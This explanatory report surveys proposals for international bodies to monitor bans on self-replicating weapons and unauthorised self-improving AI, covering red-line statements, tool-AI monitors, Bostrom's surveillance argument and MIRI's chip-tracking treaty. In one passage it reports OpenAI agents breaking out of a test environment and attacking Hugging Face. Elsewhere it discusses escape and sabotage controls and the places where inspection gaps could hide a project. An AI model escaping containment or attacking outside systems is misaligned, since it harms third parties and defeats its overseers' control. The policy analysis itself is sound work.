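# International monitoring bodies to enforce bans on self-replicating weapons and unauthorised self-improving AI: feasibility and precedents

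## What would be banned, and what a monitoring body does

States set up international monitoring bodies to check whether they are keeping their promises to one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to stop governments from secretly turning it into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but assigns no one to inspect for them. Some researchers and campaigners now want a body to monitor two newer dangers: weapons that copy themselves, and AI systems that improve themselves without permission. Inspectors would first need to know what counts as a violation, which takes some work to define for both dangers.

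### Weapons that copy themselves

A self-replicating weapon keeps making copies of itself after release, so the size of the attacker's original stock matters little. For practical purposes, anthrax does not count. The bacterium multiplies inside a victim but hardly ever passes to another person, so an attacker has to deliver a dose to everyone he wants to harm. Smallpox, or an influenza virus altered to spread better, would count because it would pass between people without further action by the attacker.

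Engineered pathogens that spread already exist in laboratories. In 2012 two research groups published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu so that it travelled through the air between ferrets. It is not publicly known whether any state holds such a virus as a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, wrote in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) that AI tools could make it possible within a few years to design pathogens more transmissible than natural ones if nobody builds guardrails first.

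Chemists have made mirror-image proteins but not yet a mirror-image bacterium. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use the right-handed versions throughout. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. Some of the biologists who once worked towards making a mirror cell now want that work to stop. Molecular replicators, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1986, are even further off. These hypothetical machines of molecular size would assemble copies of themselves from the matter around them.

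Self-copying malicious software, by contrast, is decades old. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. Worms have so far been damaging but survivable, because people can patch a machine or switch it off. AI may change that. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. An agent that could also copy itself onto the machines it broke into would be a worm capable of planning, and it would fall under both bans.

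Much of the weapons ban is already law. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it would presumably cover a mirror bacterium as well as smallpox. Whether an agent is banned depends on its purpose, however. A laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to make a vaccine, but the same freezers and staff could be used to make a weapon. Specialists call such equipment and knowledge dual-use. For biological weapons, a new body would mostly add inspectors to an existing ban. No arms control treaty covers computer worms or molecular replicators.

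### AI that improves itself

The AI ban has no such base, and its boundary is harder to draw because the leading laboratories all use AI to build AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with little human work in between. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Some quite different practices fall between ordinary programming and that end point.

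In the mildest case, engineers use AI to write code. A person picks the problem, the model drafts a solution and the person reviews it.

Further along, AI runs most of a research programme while people choose the direction. Anthropic published a small example in April 2026. It gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 in computing. People still chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

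In a closed loop, people no longer take part in the work. Models choose the questions and train a successor, which then takes over. Anthropic expects the pace of progress would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how fast the systems found more efficient algorithms. The company writes that it has not reached this point.

At the end of 2026 the leading laboratories are somewhere between assisted coding and AI-run research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. The company says it now has an "automated research intern"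 that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities at OpenAI, and more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In September Anthropic rated its newest public model, Claude Fable 5.1, "well below" its human researchers and engineers. Two months later METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because METR's data included unreleased models stronger than anything on sale, and METR also found that AI could not yet make highly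 significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

### What "unauthorised" adds

A workable ban has to catch the closed loop and leave routine practice alone. The published wordings attempt this in different ways.

The older one comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended its Beijing session in March 2024, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants asked that no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

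The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is deliberately vaguer. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The text urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but it doesn't list forbidden acts. The FAQ on the campaign's website comes closest to a definition, giving as one example a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaigners say they endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

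The campaigners present their formula as the scientists' consensus, but the two differ in one important case. The Beijing scientists required a person both to approve and to assist, so a loop that runs without people breaks their rule even if the head of the laboratory approved it. The campaigners' example doesn't require assistance, so such a loop could be allowed, provided that somebody had authorised it and the system could not start one by itself.

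Neither formula specifies whose approval counts. If any employee's approval is enough, the rule restrains the machine but not the company. The World Economic Forum (2025) seems to have this narrow sense in mind when it lists "unauthorized self-replication" among the things an AI system must never do. Under a treaty, self-improvement would be unauthorised if it lacked the approval required by law or by the treaty itself, and a public authority would make the decision instead of the developer. Inspectors would then have something definite to ask for, a licence. However, two laboratories could carry out identical work, one lawfully and one not, and nobody could tell which was which by watching the work alone.

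The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), from a meeting of Nobel laureates and others at the Vatican, says that no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them. It does not require permission, so compliance would depend on whether those means work. The declaration also concerns what an organisation does, whereas the two earlier formulas concern what a system is able to do. This difference matters greatly to an inspector, because an ability shows up only in tests, which require access to the model, while a research programme uses chips, electricity and staff that an outsider has at least some chance of noticing.

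### Why one body for both

Nathan Helm-Burger, who has worked on tests of whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, groups self-replicating weapons with self-improving AI in *A path to human autonomy* because both "can arise anywhere and quickly overwhelm the world". The reasoning rests on how doubling works. If an outbreak doubles every four days, N cases grow to N × 2^(t/4) after t days, and a hundred cases become about 100,000 in forty days. An attacker who begins with ten cases instead of a hundred reaches the same total only about thirteen days later. A small start is therefore nearly as bad as a large one, and the problem doubles with every four days that it goes unnoticed.

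Nuclear weapons do not replicate, so a state that hides one bomb has only that bomb and needs more uranium or plutonium to make another. An inspectorate that catches most cheats has therefore done most of its job. Helm-Burger points out that international efforts have reduced the spread of nuclear weapons without reliably preventing it, and doubts that a similar effort would be enough where any single failure could end civilisation.

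The argument is stronger for pathogens than for AI, because a virus can find hosts everywhere, while a closed research loop needs computing power that at present large laboratories have and hobbyists don't. Several treaty proposals rely on this when they limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Helm-Burger expects the barrier to fall. He thinks self-improving systems could find algorithms efficient enough for anyone to repeat the process on a home computer, though he considers this less likely within five years than the other advances he forecasts. Until something like that happens, dangerous self-improvement has to begin in a large building with a large electricity supply, so "anywhere" overstates the difficulty.

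A more practical reason to consider the two together is that AI can help people make the pathogen. At the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in 2026, the scientists called on states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

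Monitoring means collecting information about what states, firms and people do. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping to an agreement. Enforcement means acting to stop or punish a violation. People often call all three "monitoring", which hides how much power they are asking for. The OPCW's inspectors have verified the destruction of every declared chemical stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but they cannot punish a government that refuses to cooperate. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

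METR's work at Anthropic shows the same division between monitoring and verification on a small scale. Anthropic had planned to strengthen security and internal monitoring by the time its AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it reported that it did not believe it had reached that threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. For the monitoring part, METR spent 11 weeks collecting internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. Verification went less smoothly. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that research had doubled in speed, but the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, so the threshold is within the margin of error. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public version. These problems arose even though Anthropic was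 cooperating and had set the threshold itself.

An inspector who suspected a violation would have a much harder job in an unwilling country. Anthropic distinguishes detecting a forbidden training run from verifying that a rival has stopped, and calls detection the lower standard. It thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for older weapons, because a training run is easier to conceal than a missile silo and its inputs have many other uses. Later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* called for research into independent verification, which suggests that the IDAIS scientists did not consider existing methods sufficient.

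The proposals differ on enforcement. The Global Call's organisers would leave licences, audits and penalties to national governments, and an international body modelled on the IAEA would only check compliance. The Beijing scientists wanted to make access to world markets depend on whether a country's rules passed an international audit. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the laboratories' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

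An enforcer who forbids one kind of training run would also have to check what the chips are used for next. In August 2026 OpenAI put security restrictions on its Astra model, and the following week the model's chip allocation in the training workloads the company tracked fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop.

### Where the proposals part

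Writers on these problems take four positions. Helm-Burger, whose proposal is the most ambitious, wants worldwide enforcement that relies on powerful tool AI, meaning AI that does the tasks people give it and has no goals of its own. Researchers dispute whether very capable systems can stay that way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has drafted a treaty closer to existing nuclear treaties, under which an International Superintelligence Agency would track AI chips and send inspectors. Other writers expect rival powers to accept only limited deals, in which each side checks that the other keeps a few narrow promises. A fourth group wants no policing body, because they think it would fail or its powers would be dangerous in themselves.

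Much of this disagreement concerns facts. The camps differ over whether anyone can detect a violation when a weapons laboratory resembles a vaccine laboratory, whether AI can be trusted to do the inspecting, and whether states would let the monitor in. They also disagree about breakout time, the interval between the start of a violation and the point at which nobody can undo it. No one knows how long this would be for a runaway AI process. Helm-Burger wants researchers to measure it in tightly secured experiments, since a deadline of days would call for different institutions than a deadline of several months.

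## The case for a world monitor that runs on tool AI

In *A path to human autonomy*, Helm-Burger plans for a bad case in which AI and biotechnology keep accelerating. In this scenario, within about five years AI can do nearly all computer work, begin improving itself, run most laboratory biology through robots and design weapons that could destroy civilisation. He puts the chance of this above 1%, which he thinks is enough to plan for. He wants a government to take over the leading AI laboratories, have them build powerful but obedient tools, and use the tools to police AI research and self-replicating weapons everywhere else. He devotes much of his argument to why milder measures would fail.

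### Why lesser measures might fail

Helm-Burger thinks that a pause on large training runs, which campaigners have often called for, would speed up AI progress. He thinks better algorithms cause that progress and giant runs are a result of it, and he doubts that language models are quite the right design for general intelligence. Engineers who could no longer build bigger models would look for better designs. When the pause ended, the next large run might use those designs to produce a model thousands or millions of times more capable. A government that wanted to slow AI would therefore have to move the researchers and chips to other work as well, which is much harder to enforce.

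This depends on how much algorithms matter. Helm-Burger put the gains from better algorithms at about a thousandfold since the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Vladimir Nesov, replying under the essay, put them at 5 to 20 times. He argued that if the thousandfold figure were right, somebody should have been able to match Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about 2 × 10^23 operations of training compute, costing some $300,000, and nobody had come close. That evidence dates from 2024, before AI did much of the research itself. But if Nesov's estimate still holds, a pause on large training runs would slow progress more than Helm-Burger allows.

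A ban aimed only at AI that does AI research has a different weakness. In 2024 Helm-Burger thought coding assistants were speeding up the work by 5 to 20%, and he feared a runaway feedback loop once the gain passed 100%. METR's best guess for Anthropic in 2026 is a doubling of speed, which is exactly that threshold. Helm-Burger expects some individuals to stumble on better algorithms and pull ahead, so inspectors who watched only the top twenty laboratories would miss them. A ban on all AI research would cover those people in principle. But research doesn't need a large block of computing power, so enforcers would have to control every unmonitored personal computer in the world, which he dismisses as infeasible. His own monitor would need nearly the same reach, and he is counting on AI to make that possible.

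That leaves a regime like the one for nuclear weapons. Helm-Burger objects that a single failure could be fatal. If n groups each attempt a forbidden project and inspectors stop each one with probability q, they stop all of them with probability q^n. With fifty attempts, inspectors who stop each one with 95% probability have about an 8% chance of stopping them all. At 99% the chance is about 60%, and to reach 90% they would have to stop 99.8% of attempts. This calculation is surely too pessimistic, because it treats every missed attempt as a catastrophe when many would fail anyway, but it does show why a "mostly effective" regime is little comfort to him.

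### The government project

Helm-Burger would nationalise the frontier laboratories and require their researchers to work for the state. He expects bureaucracy to slow the work, which he counts as a benefit. Secrecy would keep new algorithms from leaking, and outsiders could not use the project's unreleased models to speed up their own research. The project would probably still reach human-level AI before open-source developers did, and its staff could study that AI while it was confined. Clear evidence of danger might then persuade governments to go further. The project could also build narrow AI tools for surveillance and enforcement that were "previously intractable". He thinks nationalisation would gain a couple of years, maybe three.

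Nationalising the researchers fits awkwardly with his case against a pause. They would still be doing research, so they would presumably still develop the better algorithms he fears, inside the project. The plan would then depend entirely on keeping those algorithms secret, but he writes elsewhere in the essay that proprietary knowledge eventually leaks.

He wants mutual inspection treaties for the rest of the world, covering all relevant biology and computing facilities. Emergency teams, trained and stationed in advance, would respond to alarms. Testing airliners' wastewater might give the first alarm for a pathogen. He would also prepare quarantine sites, stocks of protective equipment and food, and better air filtration in public places. Most of these precautions against disease would be worth having even if nobody built the monitor.

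States would have to agree to all this or submit to it, and Helm-Burger describes three ways that could happen. On the "forceful path", whoever leads in recursive self-improvement gains enough of an advantage to seize power over everyone else. On the "cutthroat path", a council of states agrees to punish defectors and stays ready to use violence instantly, a standoff he expects to be tenser than the Cold War. On the "gentle path", a grassroots movement creates a democratic world government in under five years, which he concedes is "a high ask". He likes none of the three much, though he prefers domination by one power to extinction or a catastrophic global war.

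He also admits that he does not know who should control the AI. He fears that a president who commanded it could end democracy at will. He jokes about giving it to Switzerland, but adds that the power might corrupt the Swiss too. He calls for new governance structures but says he has no clear plan to recommend, which is a large gap in a proposal to monitor the whole world.

### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

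The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), made a more careful case for the same kind of monitor. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. For dangers of this kind, which individuals could unleash, his argument runs roughly as follows:

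1. Continued invention may give individuals or small groups the means to devastate civilisation. Bostrom sets the bar at the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
2. A few people would use those means even at high cost to themselves. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Nobody can reliably remove the danger by halting invention, changing people's motives, keeping secrets, restricting materials or threatening punishment.
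4. States would therefore have to stop such people before they act, which takes constant surveillance and the ability to step in at once.
5. One state that refused would leave everybody exposed, so some global authority must be able to make every state comply.
6. The danger could become clear only hours or days before an attack, while the surveillance system would take years to build. States would have to build it beforehand.

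Bostrom leaves open whether a "black ball" exists, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, but he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that none does. The "apocalyptic residual", the people who would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, need not be large. He finds it plausible that it includes more than one person in a million, which would now mean over 8,000 people.

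The case depends mostly on the claim that nothing milder would work. Even if better mental health care or less extremism halved the number of would-be attackers, Bostrom estimates that the risk would fall by only 5 or 10%. He treats it as about equally likely that the new technology would let one attacker kill a million people, ten million, and so on by factors of ten up to everyone alive. That range spans about four factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers offsets log10(2), or 0.3, of one factor, which is roughly 7.5% of the range.

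His description of the surveillance is deliberately unpleasant. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and refers anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

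Bostrom does not endorse such a monitor. He describes a system built in advance and left on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism". He presents his argument as one consideration among several and says its strength depends on how probable the black ball is. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

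The argument also weakens if a dangerous project has to pass through a bottleneck. Controlling materials as common as glass and batteries would mean policing everyone. For engineered pathogens, Bostrom suggests background checks on staff in certain laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He thinks such measures protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time. A body enforcing only two bans may not need the general protection he wants.

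### Earlier designs for the monitor

Drexler proposed an automated defence of this sort in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that described molecular replicators. He argued for "active shields", defensive machines that would work somewhat like white blood cells, finding and destroying dangerous replicators wherever they appeared. A shield would have to cope with anything an intelligent enemy might design, so he suggested that engineers develop it by running both sides of an arms race in the laboratory. Nanotechnology Now's *The Superswarm Option* (2004) calls the concept "seemingly suicidal" but admits that the alternative is also, in its own way, insane.

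Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to calculate whether such an attack could be detected in time. He estimated that the smallest plausible machine able to feed on living things would need about 100 seconds to copy itself, and that in theory its descendants could consume the biosphere in under three hours. But copying uses energy and gives off heat, so monitors looking for hot spots would easily detect replicators that fast. A population slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would need around 20 months to do the same, which leaves time to respond. He recommended infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's whole surface, a moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate by themselves, and research into defences.

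Freitas worried more about a patient attacker, whose replicators might multiply quietly and turn destructive only once there were enough of them. Defenders would want to catch them in the quiet phase. Freitas calculated that 10^21 microscopic monitors, spending 100 seconds on each cell, could examine every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year, using some 10 gigawatts of power. He was asking about physical limits, and physics seems to allow this, though the number of machines is absurd. His less demanding method, looking for heat, could partly apply to AI, since large training runs use a lot of electricity. It would not help against a virus, which can spread around the world without producing detectable heat.

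Drexler later thought that fear of accidental replicators had become excessive. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories do not need free-roaming replicators, and that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. The press release for their paper, Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), calls the fear "overactive".

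In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a single system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would be built with a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and within 200 years it would hand over to a more intelligent successor. Goertzel thought the idea deserved serious study but did not recommend it. The nanny would be an agent that decides and acts for itself, so everyone's safety would depend on the designers getting its goals right before they switched it on. Helm-Burger wants a machine that provides similar protection without pursuing goals of its own.

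### What counts as a tool

Writers use "tool AI" in several senses. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the example of Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A tool AI in this sense calculates which action would best serve some purpose and explains the result to a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

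Drexler drew the line elsewhere in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources, as a translation program does. Some services would act on the world, but none would need open-ended goals. The physicist Max Tegmark defines a tool by whether people can control it, and he would make developers prove this with quantitative guarantees before release. By his definition, an AI that worked independently for weeks could be a tool. Some of his readers found this confusing, because most people think of a tool as something that does nothing until somebody uses it.

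Helm-Burger cites Drexler and Tegmark. He asks for AI that is purely obedient and "corrigible", meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. He would also use general agents up to a safe level of power, under strict controls against escape and sabotage. His monitor could therefore include systems that Karnofsky would call agents.

### Whether the watcher can stay a tool

A monitor that met Karnofsky's strict definition could still compare satellite images, chip sales, DNA orders and laboratory records, and flag suspicious buildings for an analyst. People would decide whether to send a team. Their workload could be manageable, depending largely on how accurate AI inspectors turn out to be. Suppose a system watches eight billion people and raises one false alarm for every 10,000 person-days. About 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review the resulting 800,000 alarms a day,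 at ten minutes each. A hundred times as many false alarms would require 1.7 million officers.

Keeping people in charge also makes an AI slower and less capable. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this pushes developers towards agents. An AI that may only advise has to wait for a person, so in a fast business such as share trading it loses to one that acts. An advisory AI also learns less well. Choosing data and experiments, and deciding where to use computing power, are already kinds of action, and a system that does these things itself should outperform one whose makers do them for it.

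Both points apply to a world monitor. Its opponents would hide and change their methods, so a person or an AI would constantly have to decide where to look next. A state monopoly would escape the commercial pressure that Branwen describes and could act more slowly than a trading firm, but it would still have to keep up with the people it was trying to catch.

Developments since 2016 have mostly supported Branwen's view, and the leading laboratories now delegate much of their own research to agents. Another commenter on *A path to human autonomy* expects general AI to be easier to build than superhuman tools, because an agent that directs its own learning has an enormous advantage over a tool that people must design. If so, the government project would have a powerful agent before it had an equally powerful tool, and officials under pressure might well use the agent.

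In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a capable system that would have no goals in the world and carry out no plans. One part would build theories that could explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system could also estimate the probability that each action proposed by an AI agent would cause harm, so that a simple rule could block the risky ones. An inspectorate could ask it how likely a data centre is, given the evidence, to be running a forbidden training job, or which inspection would reduce the uncertainty most. A person would then decide what to do.

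If it worked, this would answer much of Branwen's point about learning, since a system can give good advice on where to look without pursuing anything itself. But Bengio's paper is a research plan and doesn't demonstrate a system strong enough for the job. A person would also still have to approve each step, so the delay would remain. An impatient official could remove the delay quite easily with a program that repeatedly queries the Scientist AI for the best action and carries it out. The combination is an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Keeping the monitor a tool would therefore require rules about what people may connect it to, and someone able to enforce those rules against the government that owns it.

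Helm-Burger does not expect tools to be enough for long. He thinks powerful agents will become easier and easier to build, until no ban can hold. His proposed defence at that point is "digital people", conscious minds in software with human values, who could improve themselves and keep ahead of any rogue AI. The monitor would have to work until they had a good head start. His plan therefore also depends on inventing digital people, which nobody yet knows how to do.

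## The case for a treaty agency that tracks chips and sends inspectors

Advanced AI depends on scarce, specialised chips, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty based on that dependence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full draft text, with a commentary and a precedent for almost every provision. The treaty covers only AI. Most of its methods would not carry over to engineered pathogens, because biologists do not depend on any equally scarce machine.

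The treaty's purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The authors note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they consider that risk unacceptable. They would limit what goes into a model rather than its abilities, because they think nobody can predict those abilities before training, so a rule about them would come too late.

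The limits would have to apply everywhere. The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

### What the agreement forbids

The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, required. Developers would need permission for training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, which the agency would monitor. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Companies could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were over the 10^24 limit by mid-2025, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

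A second limit applies to hardware. No one could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, provide. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The number was chosen to fit the training limits. On optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A weakness of the rule is that sixteen unmonitored chips could pass the 10^23 limit on retraining an existing model in about ten weeks.

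Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended. This defines "unauthorised" much more precisely than the red-line statements do.

As precedents for numerical limits, the authors cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They say such precedents show that a measure is feasible, but not that it would work for AI. That caution is justified, because the 1974 treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after years of argument over how to measure the explosions.

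### Who would run it

MIRI's ideas about the agency have changed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is probably the older version, and it creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The book is by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under *Article III* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the ISIA has three organs:

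- The Conference of the Parties includes every member state. It meets at least once a year, sets policy and adopts the budget.
- The Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the Conference elects for two-year terms. It approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and appoints the Director-General.
- The Technical Secretariat, under the Director-General, does the daily work. Its seven divisions cover chip tracking and manufacturing, chip use, research controls, the collection of intelligence, technical reviews, administration and finance, and legal compliance.

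If waiting for a vote would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Governments often take years to amend a treaty, and a new training method could make a permitted run dangerous much sooner. But this is a lot of power for one official, who could presumably outlaw work that a company had begun legally.

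The November 2025 paper replaces the ISIA with a coalition. The coalition's Executive Council at first has only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body takes over the seven divisions, and its Director-General keeps the thirty-day power. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects who holds power over AI.

It also changes how the agency would treat an ordinary developer. Under the ISIA, a company that reported a medium-sized training run could go ahead if it heard nothing for thirty days, though the agency could extend the period. The agency would keep the details confidential unless it found a violation. Under the later version, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Either government could therefore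 hold up a company's work anywhere in the coalition, including in the other's territory.

### Finding the chips

The agency would have to locate chips before it could monitor them. An appendix to the paper gives a timetable that starts with the largest clusters.

| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time needed for 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
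| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

For all but the very largest clusters, the deadline falls at about when the owner could finish a forbidden run started on the first day. But the appendix does not quite match the treaty, because Article V gives governments only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit.

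Each government would search its own territory. It would order owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with the sales records of chip and server makers. It could pay people to hand chips over, and buy broken ones so that nobody repaired them. Police could pose as buyers to catch smugglers. By one estimate, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone would miss many chips.

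Governments would also have to check on each other. A site with 10,000 chips usually has its own electrical substation and gives off enough heat for satellites to detect. Inspectors would visit places with unusually high power use, and the paper suggests visiting every aluminium smelter in case one has secretly become a data centre. Small clusters are much harder to find. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the paper came out, Scher (2025) called the search feasible for big data centres and "sort of unclear" for small ones.

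New chips should be easier to follow because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Scher guesses that about three factories produce the main component of nearly all AI chips. Inspectors would record each chip at these factories and follow it to a monitored site. The authors acknowledge that China's own chip industry complicates this plan.

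Their precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh or sometimes x-ray the vehicles that came out. A missile is easier to recognise from outside than a chip, so the agency would need access to more of the production process.

To encourage states to join, the treaty would let members buy AI chips and generally bar sales to non-members. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The authors say this goes further than anything they could readily find in earlier treaties.

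### Checking what the chips compute

Companies could keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. The draft lists methods including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Data centre owners would also declare what their chips had done, and the agency would repeat some of the work elsewhere to check whether the results matched.

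Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group processes part of the data and repeatedly exchanges its changes to the model with the others. Groups that are only answering users' questions have little to exchange, so they could still work with slow connections, but training would become very inefficient.

If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive checks. This would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but it would also create an obvious place to hide a project.

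The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and every commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident safety inspectors. These examples show that an industry can tolerate continuous surveillance. They are less helpful as a guide to monitoring chips, because a seal shows only whether someone has opened a container and a camera can't show what a chip is computing. Scher describes research in this area as early-stage, and estimates that it will take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report on themselves against the wishes of a government that owned them.

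### Controlling research

The agency would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would ban some of this work outright and monitor the rest. Any training run large enough to need permission could use only techniques on an approved list. The list would also help inspectors, since a developer who used an unfamiliar technique would reveal that somebody had done forbidden research.

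Inspectors would look for such research directly by interviewing people who used to do it, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. That is few enough people for intelligence agencies to follow. As a precedent, they cite an international centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. This example suggests that governments should pay researchers as well as question them.

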